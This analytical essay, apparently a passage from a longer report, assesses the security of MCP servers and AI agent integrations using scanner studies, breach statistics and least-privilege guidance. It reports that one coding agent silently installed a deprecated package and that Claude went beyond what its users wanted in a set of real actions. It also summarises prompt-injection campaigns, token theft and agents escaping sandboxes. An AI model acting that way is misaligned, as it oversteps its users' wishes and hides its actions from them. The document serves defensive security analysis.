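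Other scanners have the same problem. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 servers and could run more than half of them. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts the researchers checked by hand were correct, and the scanners often disagreed. On Zha and colleagues' sample of 100 servers, a Tencent scanner made 191 reports, of which 70 were correct, and a Cisco scanner made two, both wrong.

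Scanners also miss real attacks. According to *When MCP Servers Attack*, one public scanner caught only 4 of 120 servers that the researchers had made malicious. An organisation that scans every integration may therefore be checking much less than it thinks. Users will also probably start to ignore a scanner that flags nearly everything.

### Signs of malice

In June 2025, VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* reported that a preliminary AI audit had flagged nearly 8% of the repositories as possibly malicious. That figure counts only suspected cases, and VirusTotal notes that developers can publish critical vulnerabilities without bad intentions.

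The 5.5% rate of possible tool poisoning cited earlier comes from Hasan, Li and colleagues' *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025). The researchers collected 1,899 servers but completed the scan for tool poisoning on only 73 because it was so laborious. The figure therefore represents four servers, and some of those may just have badly written descriptions.

### Where servers run and who can use them

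An October 2026 review by OX Security, which sells security products, covered 15,465 server listings in five registries, with 5,095 different hostnames (the internet names of the machines that run the servers). About 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, and 0.45% led through services that people use to put a personal computer online. The review, which an OX employee described in The Hacker News, didn't count flaws or malicious servers.

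A foreign location isn't a security problem in itself, and a German company may prefer a server in Germany. Dead addresses are more worrying. About 2.3% of the hostnames no longer worked, and six belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server. Even a careful check of the server a year earlier wouldn't protect a user from this.

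OX Security also submitted a malicious test server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review.

Many servers also handle logins poorly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers that were live on the internet in July 2026 and found that 91.8% didn't use OAuth, though some may have used another kind of login. The study concludes that no security check consistently takes place when a server goes online. In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) looked at more than 5,200 open-source servers for Astrix, another security company, and found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on long-lived ones.

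### Coding agents that install abandoned servers

A coding agent sometimes chooses the integration itself, for example when a developer asks it to set up a connection to GitHub. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research by the security company Glow, which read transcripts of real coding sessions. In one session, the agent chose an old server from Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains. The old server's maintainers archived it in May 2025 and no longer fix it.

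Glow found the same pattern in several coding agents, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It looked at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server, meaning one that its maintainers have withdrawn. In 98% of these sessions, the agent seems to have remembered the old name from its training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the package by name. Because Glow looked only at these sessions, the 98% doesn't show how often agents install or suggest deprecated servers.

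Glow also found four serious flaws in Anthropic's archived servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent operate a web browser. An attacker could use a prompt injection to run commands on the developer's computer, even though the developer had only approved browsing. The maintainers said they would not fix it. Glow hasn't seen anyone exploit these flaws, but npm has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025.

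The maintainers offered to consider marking the package as deprecated on npm. That might not help much, because in one session an agent looked up a package, read that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found many actively maintained projects, but also a long tail of outdated ones that may still contain exploitable flaws. An agent can fetch and start a server without adding it to any list of installed software, so a company may not know that it has an outdated server for its security team to review.

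### How organisations approve integrations

All these surveys describe what developers publish, while premise 1 is about what organisations and users check. A company could end up with good servers from a poor selection through either careful checking or luck.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* points out that developers review the security of an ordinary programming interface before building it into a product, but an end user with no security training can install an MCP server directly. This explains how an integration can escape review, but doesn't show how often that happens.

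Minor tools are likely to get less security review than major ones. A new payroll system needs a budget and usually a contract, so several people have a chance to ask about security. A free tool that formats the weekly update needs neither, and an employee can add it in a minute. The Vercel breach is consistent with this, since the attacker got in through a small tool that one employee had connected to a work account. But the breach alone doesn't show that Vercel had checked its larger suppliers more carefully.

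Administrators have some controls, such as a GitHub setting that limits Copilot to additions that come through plugins, but the setting's existence doesn't show how many companies have turned it on.

A direct test of premise 1 would list the integrations at a sample of companies and compare how thoroughly the company reviewed each one with how much it would lose if that integration failed. None of the surveys of public servers did this. It would also help to know what the companies were trying to protect, because spending less time on a minor tool makes sense if the tool can't reach anything valuable, but is a mistake if the company considered only the tool's importance and not what it can reach.

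### Minor servers compared with important ones

Zhao and colleagues sorted their servers by function, which allows a rough comparison. For some of their categories, the table gives the share of servers with each risky capability.

| Kind of server | Number of servers | Takes in outside text | Reads private data | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and email | 54 | 5.6% | 16.7% | 37.0% |
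| Development and testing | 110 | 9.1% | 29.1% | 3.6% |
| Cloud services | 62 | 1.6% | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| Social media | 36 | 27.8% | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| Multimedia processing | 84 | 1.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Maps and transport | 28 | 7.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A weather lookup is probably most like the maps and transport servers, which had the fewest risky capabilities. Email and development servers, which many offices depend on, had far more. Minor servers therefore don't look especially dangerous here, but the table only covers what the tools do when they work as intended. A hostile weather server on someone's laptop could read files even if it offered no tool for doing so.

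Hasan and colleagues found a server for Apple's Notes app that needed access to the user's entire disk. Few people would consider a notes helper important, but this one could read everything on the computer. The scanner didn't flag it because it checked only the tools' descriptions.

Popularity is another rough substitute for importance. Li and colleagues counted 1,837 sensitive operations in servers with ten or fewer GitHub stars, more than in popular servers, and concluded that little-known servers are often riskier. Their totals don't establish this, because there may be many more little-known servers. TrendAI calculated averages and found that the number of problems per server barely changed with popularity. It also found no significant difference between servers that a directory had verified and those it hadn't. Choosing a server because it is popular or verified may therefore add very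 little safety.

### Official connectors and repairs

People who doubt that minor integrations are checked less carefully can point out that official connectors from large companies have also had serious problems, so poor checking isn't specific to minor tools. For example, researchers used the GitHub server to expose private repositories. The usual reply is that someone is more likely to find and fix a flaw in an official connector.

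Some evidence suggests that official servers have fewer flaws to begin with. Hasan and colleagues ran a general code scanner on 583 servers with at least ten stars and found flaws in 42 (7.2%), none of which were among the 61 official servers. If official servers had flaws as often as the rest, the scanner should have flagged about five of them, so the difference is probably real. However, the scanner recognises only certain mistakes. In half of the affected servers, it found passwords or keys that the developer had left in the code, and a large company may be better at avoiding this mistake than others.

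TrendAI found 77 problems in seven connectors made by one commercial vendor. The vendor's connectors are important integrations because they link to companies' financial, personnel and identity systems.

The evidence on repairs is thinner. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) followed 53 disclosed flaws in 45 servers. Developers took an average of 37.3 days to fix a flaw, and the flaws still open when the study ended had been public for an average of 92.3 days. Of the 41 repairs they examined, four didn't fully work. Shi and colleagues didn't separate official servers from the others, so these figures don't help to test the reply.

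A large company may have the staff to fix a problem quickly but still decide that it isn't a problem, or that the product is too old to be worth fixing. Anthropic repaired the Plugin4Shell flaw in Claude Code three months before it became public. However, the four unrepaired flaws that Glow found are in servers that Anthropic itself published. OX Security also reports that when it described a flaw in the way MCP starts local servers, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "by design".

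Even a clear difference between official and unofficial servers wouldn't prove premise 1, because an official server isn't necessarily an important one. A forecasting company can publish an official weather server that users could easily do without, while a business may access its main database through an unofficial server that a volunteer wrote.

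## Are integrations weaker than the other ways in?

Premise 4 is that peripheral integrations are an easier way in than other routes. Whether this is true depends on what "weakest" means. Even an unchecked integration isn't the weakest way into a company if a phone call to the help desk works better.

### Three meanings of "weakest"

The "weakest" way into an organisation can mean the one attackers use most often, the one that is easiest to break into, or the one that gives them the most access, and these may be three different entry points.

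Integrations could be the route attackers use most often. Finding out would require a count of real break-ins that lists AI integrations as a separate category.

Integrations could be the easiest route per attempt, but a count of break-ins can't show this because it leaves out failed attempts. If attackers send a million phishing emails and publish ten malicious plugins, phishing may cause more breaches even though each plugin is more likely to work. The comparison needs a success rate for every route, measured against similar targets.

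Or it could be the route that gives an attacker the most access for the effort. Measuring that requires knowing what each attack took to carry out and everything the attacker got into. A route that seldom works can still be the best one if a single success gives access to hundreds of companies.

Whichever meaning someone chooses, the evidence also has to separate peripheral integrations from important ones.

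### How intrusions begin

Two large annual reports give figures on how attackers get in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, combining cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurance firms. Its figures on how attackers get in come from 19,905 breaches and exclude employees' errors and misuse. *M-Trends 2026*, from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations the company carried out in 2025, but doesn't give the number of cases.

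| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing (for Mandiant, by email only) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Voice phishing (for Verizon, any invented story that wins the victim's trust) | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Break-in at a third party | No figure | 5% | 17% |

Both reports rank software flaws first overall. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that stolen credentials ranked first in every earlier edition of Verizon's report, now in its 19th year.

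Neither set of figures has a category for AI integrations, and attacks through them would fall under several headings. Mandiant counts any use of a flaw with a CVE number as an exploit, which would include EchoLeak. A break-in at a supplier such as Salesloft counts as a third-party compromise, and a poisoned software package falls under "other", which makes up 13% of all cases.

Mandiant's data still gives a rough upper limit on the share of cases that came through AI integrations. Even if every third-party, stolen-credential and "other" case had come through one, which is certainly false, the share would be 27%, less than the 32% for software flaws. Some of those flaws could also have been in AI integrations, but the three that attackers exploited most were in SAP, Oracle and Microsoft products that companies use for their central business records and documents. AI integrations were therefore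 almost certainly not the most common way in during 2025.

For cloud systems, the same calculation is inconclusive. The three groups add up to 42%, well above the 23% for voice phishing, so AI integrations could have ranked first, but the figures are no evidence that they did.

Verizon also reports that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. This figure measures involvement at any point in a breach, not the way in, so it isn't strong evidence for the claim about integrations. According to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents*, it covers companies that supply a victim's software, host its data or connect to its systems. A company that lost data through a flaw in software it had bought may therefore count towards both the 31% and the 48%.

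Both reports are also too old to include most of the incidents in this field. The thefts at Vercel and Mittwald, the Cline incident and the hijacking of Mastra all happened in 2026. Verizon also found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. More AI use probably means more integrations, so integrations could account for a larger share of break-ins now.

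### Prompt injection on the public web

Breach statistics leave out attacks that fail, so several groups have searched for attempted attacks. In April 2026, Google reported searching Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, had the Gemini model judge the purpose of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Many of the early matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

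Many of the genuine injections weren't very dangerous either. Some were pranks that changed an assistant's tone, and others were meant to make it recommend a business or stay off the site. A small number were meant to steal data, and some to delete the files of anyone using an AI assistant. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed. It found few signs of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying counts.

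*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) confirmed injections on thousands of pages and found that most came from a small set of recurring templates. Planting an injection may therefore take little skill, though filters can probably recognise copied text more easily.

Other reports from 2026 describe attempts with a clearer criminal purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten payloads found by the security company Forcepoint, whose aims included financial fraud and the theft of keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by another company, Zscaler. One used fake software documentation for a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers also raised their pages' search rankings so that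 agents would be more likely to find them. Unit 42 reported its first sighting of a page that tried to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

If prompt injection had been the easiest way to rob a company in early 2026, criminals would probably have put more work into it than Google found. But Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and doesn't contain private email, support tickets or calendar invitations, which an attacker targeting a particular company would be more likely to use. A count of planted instructions also doesn't show how many agents obeyed them, or whether the agents read the pages through a minor add-on or a browser central to their work.

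### Success per attempt

Nobody appears to have compared all the ways in on one scale, and the separate figures are hard to compare. In the Gray Swan test, a single known prompt injection succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 only 0.1% of the time, but many other models did far worse. Verizon reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that a US government list identifies as already exploited by attackers, and that the median fix took 43 days. Many companies are therefore exposed to known attacks for weeks. In phishing simulations, people fell for voice calls and text messages 40% more often than for emails. Neither the Verizon figures nor the simulations measure how often attackers break in.

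The attempts also differ in effort and reach. A phone call takes up an attacker's time and reaches one employee, while a malicious plugin takes longer to prepare but can reach anyone who installs it. OX Security got its test server listed in nine of 11 marketplaces, but an attacker gains nothing from a listing until somebody installs the server.

A fair test would give hired attackers the same time and money to break into the same companies by each route, and would record their failures. Without such a test, premise 4 is unproven if "weakest" means easiest per attempt. The answer probably also varies between companies. Phone calls may be a greater risk than integrations for a firm that runs the most resistant models and lets nobody install plugins, but the reverse could be true where employees install whatever they find.

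### Reach for the effort

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 36 prompt injection attacks from February 2023 to January 2026 and records how many of seven stages each went through, from hostile text entering the model's context to the theft or damage. It reports that at least 21 attacks went through four or more stages, although its table adds up to 22. None went through more than five.

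Eleven of the 36 attacks included lateral movement: none of the three from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024, and eight of the 21 since then. Brodt and colleagues use the term broadly. It covers a self-copying message that spread from one email assistant to another, and calendar invitations that got Gemini to control a user's smart home, although that attack stayed within one person's accounts and devices. Fewer than 11 attacks would count if the term meant only an intruder moving through a company's systems.

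The catalogue contains little direct evidence about hostile integrations. The integration itself was the way in for only two of the 36 attacks, one through a malicious MCP server and the other through a skill file, and neither attack included lateral movement. In most of the others, the instructions arrived in ordinary content such as a web page, an email or a document.

One of those attacks did gain wide access for little money. Researchers at Noma Security put instructions into a web form for sales enquiries, and Salesforce's AI agent later read them along with customer records. To get the data out, the researchers paid $5 for an expired web address that Salesforce's system still trusted. That figure doesn't account for their skill or the time they spent finding the flaw.

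Most of the catalogue consists of demonstrations like this one. Brodt and colleagues don't count the demonstrations, but most entries cite a researcher's paper, blog post or advisory. The first real financial loss Brodt and colleagues identify was in November 2024, when someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. But Freysa was a public contest with the money as its prize, and the winning message was the 482nd attempt. The winner also wrote to the agent directly, not through an integration.

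Thefts of stored tokens are better evidence that integrations are weaker. One break-in at Salesloft exposed hundreds of organisations, and the group responsible, UNC6395, was among those that Mandiant encountered most often in the Americas in 2025. But a flaw in widely used software can also expose many organisations. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before a fix existed, and six more did so afterwards. It isn't clear which attack reached more organisations for the effort involved, because nobody has published how much effort the Salesloft break-in took.

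Drift was valuable to a thief because Salesloft held tokens for many customers. A weather lookup that holds no tokens wouldn't give a thief that kind of access, even if it mattered just as little to its owner. So premise 4 is most plausible for the small group of peripheral integrations whose makers store access to many customers' systems.

### Four answers to what the weak point is

People can study the same attacks and blame different parts of them.

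Those who blame the integration can point to Drift's customers, who had no flaw of their own to fix. Stronger passwords or a better model wouldn't have protected them, but not connecting Drift to Salesforce would have. An integration is also often code written by a stranger, who can change it after it's approved. In Mandiant's cloud cases, break-ins at third parties were slightly more common than stolen credentials.

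A second answer is that the model is the weak point. Brodt and colleagues trace prompt injection to the lack of a firm boundary between instructions and data. If that is right, a company could inspect every integration, find nothing wrong, and still lose data because of a stranger's email. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), Adam Gavish of Google's AI security team writes that developers can't solve this problem once and move on. This explanation fits EchoLeak and the hostile GitHub issue well, but not the stolen tokens or the fake MCP servers, because those attackers didn't need to fool a model.

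Excessive permissions matter in both kinds of attack, since a thief with a token and a manipulated model can each do only what their access allows. Mandiant found integrations with far more access than they needed, and gives the example of one that only had to read logs but could also edit or delete stored data. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani told Infosecurity Magazine that an AI browser is low-risk if it can only summarise pages. But an attacker has to get in before these permissions matter. Some tools, such as postmark-mcp, also need dangerous permissions to work.

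People and their passwords may also still be the weak point, as they were before AI agents existed. Verizon found a human element in 62% of breaches, and Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "human and systemic failures". Voice phishing was the second most common way in among Mandiant's cases. The evidence about passwords has weakened, because stolen credentials fell from 16% of those cases to 9% in a year. "Human element" is also a broad category that could include an employee choosing to install a malicious plugin.

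The most common way in is a flaw in ordinary software, which none of the four answers mentions. All four can also seem right about the same attack. In the first half of 2025, callers persuaded employees to authorise an attacker's version of a legitimate business app, which then copied their companies' data. The callers deceived people, the app was an integration, and its permissions determined what it could take. Mandiant counts these cases as voice phishing.

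### Which link counts as the way in

The Vercel breach is a good test of these answers because several separate things had to go wrong, and each could count as the way in.

| If this link counts as the way in | The weak point was |
|---|---|
| Malware that an employee of Context.ai downloaded | People and passwords |
| The token that Context.ai stored for a Vercel employee | The integration |
| The access that this token gave to the employee's Google account | Excessive permissions |
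| Customers' credentials that stayed readable unless someone marked them as sensitive | Vercel's default settings |

No step in this attack required a model to obey a hidden instruction, so the model wasn't the weak point. The record fits the other three answers equally well.

The label also depends on who is counted as the victim. For Context.ai, the attack began with malware on an employee's computer. Nudge Security treats Vercel as the victim and classes the incident as a break-in through a connected supplier. For Vercel's customers, the supplier at fault was Vercel, which hosted their data. Nudge Security notes that Verizon's report puts the Drift thefts in both groups, connected suppliers and suppliers that host data.

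How a breach is labeled also depends on the evidence investigators find. Mandiant's stolen-credentials category typically includes cases where the first sign of trouble is an attacker logging in with valid credentials. If Vercel had never traced the login back to Context.ai, its breach could have been counted as a stolen credential, with no mention of a third party.

Asking which link was necessary doesn't help, because the attack as it happened needed all of them. The Cline incident has the same problem, since it required both a bot that treated an issue's title as trusted input and a credential that the developers had failed to cancel. The Mastra attack has it too, because it was a supply-chain attack for its users and an account takeover for the maintainer.

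Vercel had no control over a Context.ai employee's computer, but a company can control which outside apps its own staff connect to their work accounts. In that practical sense, the integration was Vercel's weak point. We can't tell whether it was weaker than Vercel's other ways in, because the public record doesn't show what else the attacker tried. The attacker may have used Context.ai only because the malware happened to infect that employee's computer.

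### Biases in the record

Published demonstrations make prompt injection look more powerful than it has so far been in criminal use. Researchers can present a successful attack, such as getting an assistant to open someone's shutters, at a conference, but they usually have nothing to publish when an attack fails. Much of the evidence also comes from a few people. Of the 36 attacks in Brodt and colleagues' catalogue, 12 are Johann Rehberger's and another three come from teams that included Ben Nassi, who also co-wrote the catalogue. These 15 include six of the 11 attacks with lateral movement. The increase in lateral movement since 2023 may therefore partly reflect what a few skilled people chose to try, as well as the growing abilities of agents.

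Secrecy has the opposite effect. Verizon describes a "culture of secrecy" around breaches and often lacks the details of a case. Mandiant sees only the incidents it investigates, and its percentages leave out those where it couldn't work out how the attacker got in. It warns that some organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the evidence of how a long intrusion began may be gone by the time they discover it.

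Attacks through AI agents may be especially easy to miss. A manipulated agent uses its normal tools and permissions, so its activity may look like ordinary work. The absence of AI integrations from the breach statistics is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

Even when investigators find an attack that came through an AI connector, they have to record it in a category that predates AI agents. A wave of such attacks would show up as more third-party breaches or stolen credentials. Verizon's figure for third-party breaches rose sharply, but its published summary doesn't show how much of the increase, if any, came from AI products.

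## Giving each tool only the access it needs

An organisation can control how much an intruder would gain from a minor integration, even if nobody can settle whether such integrations are the easiest way in. Premise 2, that a peripheral integration has access to far more than its purpose requires, is false for a weather lookup that runs in a sandbox, can contact only a forecasting service, and never shares a session with the user's bank account.

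The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends this kind of limit as a response to prompt injection. In December 2025 it warned that defenders may never be able to fully mitigate such attacks and encouraged them to reduce the impact instead, according to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025).

### Least privilege when nobody knows the task

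Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the rule of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege.

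To follow this rule, someone has to be able to specify the job. A payroll program does much the same thing every month, so an administrator can list the records it needs and deny it access to the rest. An agent's job changes with each request. If a user asks why a client is unhappy, the agent may have to check the calendar, then email, a support ticket and a contract. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that such tasks can run for a long time across several systems and need more privileges as new information arrives.

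Permissions are also often broader than the tasks they are granted for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which specific actions someone has authorised. A token for sending email usually lets an agent send any message to anyone, even if the user only wanted to answer one client.

The Frontier Model Forum lists "adaptive least privilege" as an open research question: an agent would receive a permission when a task required it and lose it immediately afterwards. That is awkward for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every morning, because someone might have to approve the same access every day.

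Most peripheral tools are much easier to restrict than the agent that uses them. A weather lookup needs only a place name and a forecasting service, whatever else the user asks the agent to do. Its owner can deny it files and access tokens with almost no loss of function. The text it returns is still a risk, because the model that reads the forecast may have access to everything else.

### Narrow and short-lived tokens

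Narrow scopes and short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen token and for how long. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting others when the agent first needs them, an approach called *step-up authorisation*. A helper for the weekly update could start with permission to read files, and the user would see another request only if the helper tried to change one.

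An owner may also hesitate to revoke a broad token, because doing so stops every workflow that relies on it. But frequent requests for one more scope annoy users, so the same document recommends requesting related scopes together, which gives up some precision for convenience.

Another weakness of step-up authorisation is that permissions accumulate. Under MCP's rules, an application requesting a new scope should also request its old ones so that it doesn't lose them. An agent that needed write access for one task may therefore still have it months later.

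Short token lifetimes help little if a thief also copies the refresh token, because the thief can use it to get new access tokens. They may also help little against an intruder who still has access to the system that stores the tokens. Mittwald's attacker went unnoticed for eight days and could perhaps have copied new session tokens as customers logged in.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

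The current version of MCP took effect on July 28, 2026. By then developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), so its rules affect many integrations.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so a developer can publish a server that follows the standard and lets anyone call its tools without logging in. The table draws on that document, the protocol's *Tools* (2026) and the security guidance. The rows on tokens and scopes apply to remote servers that use authorisation.

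| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The application names the server that a token is for, and the server rejects tokens meant for any other | |
| Scopes | | The application requests only the scopes it needs |
| Tool calls | The server checks inputs and controls access | A person can refuse any call, and sees the inputs to it first |
| Local servers | Before a one-click installation, the application shows the whole command and asks for approval | The application runs the server in a sandbox with minimal access |

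The rule on tokens limits lateral movement, because a thief can't use a weather server's token to log in to a calendar server that follows the rule. The rule doesn't limit any separate credential an MCP server holds for the service behind it. For example, a server that manages sales records may accept only tokens issued for it and still have full access to the customer's sales system.

The rule on scopes includes a fallback that can produce a token with broad access. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the application asks for every scope on the server's published list. MCP's maintainers intend that list to contain only the minimum for basic use, but their guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. They defend the fallback by saying that a general-purpose application doesn't know enough about each service to choose scopes. This leaves the choice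 to the service that issues the token and to the user, who may know no more than the application does.

Local servers that communicate directly with an application on the same machine don't follow these authorisation rules and take credentials from that machine's settings. Sandboxing matters more than the token for these servers, but it is only recommended.

The July revision did tighten some rules. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), an application may no longer reuse the credentials it registered with one login service at another. A new check also helps stop a hostile login service from getting a code or token that belongs to an honest one. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement explains that this kind of attack is more common with MCP because one application connects to many servers.

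The revision also began retiring *sampling*, a feature that lets a server request text from the user's model. A weather lookup tool has little need for this. In tests on 2024 models, Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks through sampling succeeded 67.2% of the time. Sampling will keep working for at least a year, so an owner who wants to remove it sooner has to disable it in the application, if the application allows it.

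### Separate identities and tools for each task

An agent that uses an employee's login has all of that employee's permissions, and the service may not be able to tell the agent's actions from the employee's. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommends a distinct identity for each agent, with credentials limited to its task. If something goes wrong, the owner can then cancel the agent's access without locking out the employee.

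A separate identity doesn't limit access by itself, since an administrator can still grant it too much. The Frontier Model Forum adds that OAuth and similar standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated user or machine. But an agent may act for one person, pass part of the work to a second agent, and use another company's tool.

An application can also load only the tools for the current task. If the banking tool isn't available in a conversation about the weather, text in a forecast can't make the model call it. MCP partly supports this by letting a server show each user only the tools their scopes permit. But someone has to predict which tools a task needs, and if the model makes that choice during the task, hostile text may influence it. Leaving a tool out of a conversation also doesn't revoke its stored token.

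Maloyan and Namiot measured how restricting transfers between servers affects attacks and ordinary tasks. With no restrictions, agents completed 94.2% of ordinary tasks, and attacks from one server to another succeeded 61.3% of the time. When nothing could pass between servers, the attacks succeeded only 8.7% of the time, but agents completed just 61.8% of the tasks. When each transfer required the user's permission, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of the tasks.

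Those rates come from older models and the original version of MCP, but the trade-off remains. If two servers can't share data, an agent can't read a settings file through one and use it to query a database through the other. A weather lookup is rarely part of such tasks. A company could therefore strictly isolate its minor tools, let its database and file tools work together, and lose much less than those figures suggest.

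### Sandboxes and network limits

The NCSC recommends running higher-risk agents in sandboxes, denying network connections by default where possible, and allowing only those the task requires. A weather lookup would need only one connection. If the fake cryptocurrency helpers had run this way, their malware would have found no saved passwords and could not have sent any out.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance." Someone has to configure each new capability, and any tool that needs network or host access weakens the isolation. A developer whose build fails because of a blocked connection may turn off the sandbox to finish the job.

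An attacker can also steal data through a permitted connection, as happened with postmark-mcp's connection to the email service. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape.

### How often people approve prompts

A permission prompt asks the user to allow or refuse an action before it happens. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. It had reported 93% in an earlier article.

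In Anthropic's study of paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. The testers also became less careful as they worked, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were safe.

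The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone working on their own project. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

People seem to pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some presumably do so because they want a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure attention to safety, but it does show that these users don't approve everything.

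Many users also avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts people click through may create only an illusion of oversight.

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and in the same study Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed. Auto mode did worse on an earlier, harder set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Careful review is hard to get, but it seems more likely if the agent asks once before sending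 money than if it asks before every file it opens.

### Inventories and revocation

An organisation can only cancel access it knows about, so it helps to keep an inventory of each integration, who is responsible for it, and what it can reach. The NCSC advises organisations to count API keys, OAuth grants and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's potential "blast radius", meaning everything a failure could affect. It also advises them to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, including by cutting its network access.

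Revocation works only after someone notices a problem. It can also fail if a system checks permissions once at startup and keeps relying on the result. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that an attacker can exploit such an outdated decision to act without authorisation. Cancelling a token takes full effect only if the service checks permission at each request.

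An inventory is most useful for the integrations that people have forgotten, such as a helper that an employee tried once.

### Official guidance

Six agencies wrote the Australian guidance in May 2026, including the NCSC, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the US National Security Agency. They recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

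The agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical scenario very close to premise 2. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed the actions. The scenario shows that security experts at six agencies in five countries consider this route plausible, but not that anyone has used it.

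In separate advice that month, the NCSC told organisations to give agents the minimum access for the shortest time, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports. On August 20, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, it published the more detailed advice on identities, sandboxes and networks. There, the NCSC also tells organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards. This advice is interim, and the NCSC is still developing formal guidance to replace it.

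The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included least privilege in SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, long before today's AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum considers the catalogue still relevant to the infrastructure agents run on. A company can follow it to limit an agent's account, but it doesn't include a way to predict what access the agent will need next.

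### Meta's Rule of Two

Most of these controls apply to one tool or one account. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies to the combination. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

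This resembles the lethal trifecta, but the third property is broader, because it also covers an agent that deletes files.

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox, and sends replies. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, deny it access to the real inbox, or require approval for replies to anyone the user doesn't already trust. Each restriction removes one property and makes the assistant less useful in a different way.

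Meta says an agent that needs all three properties shouldn't operate on its own. A person should approve its actions, or the developer should find another reliable way to check them. Given how often people approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, this exception could undo much of the protection. Meta itself notes that a design that follows the rule can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

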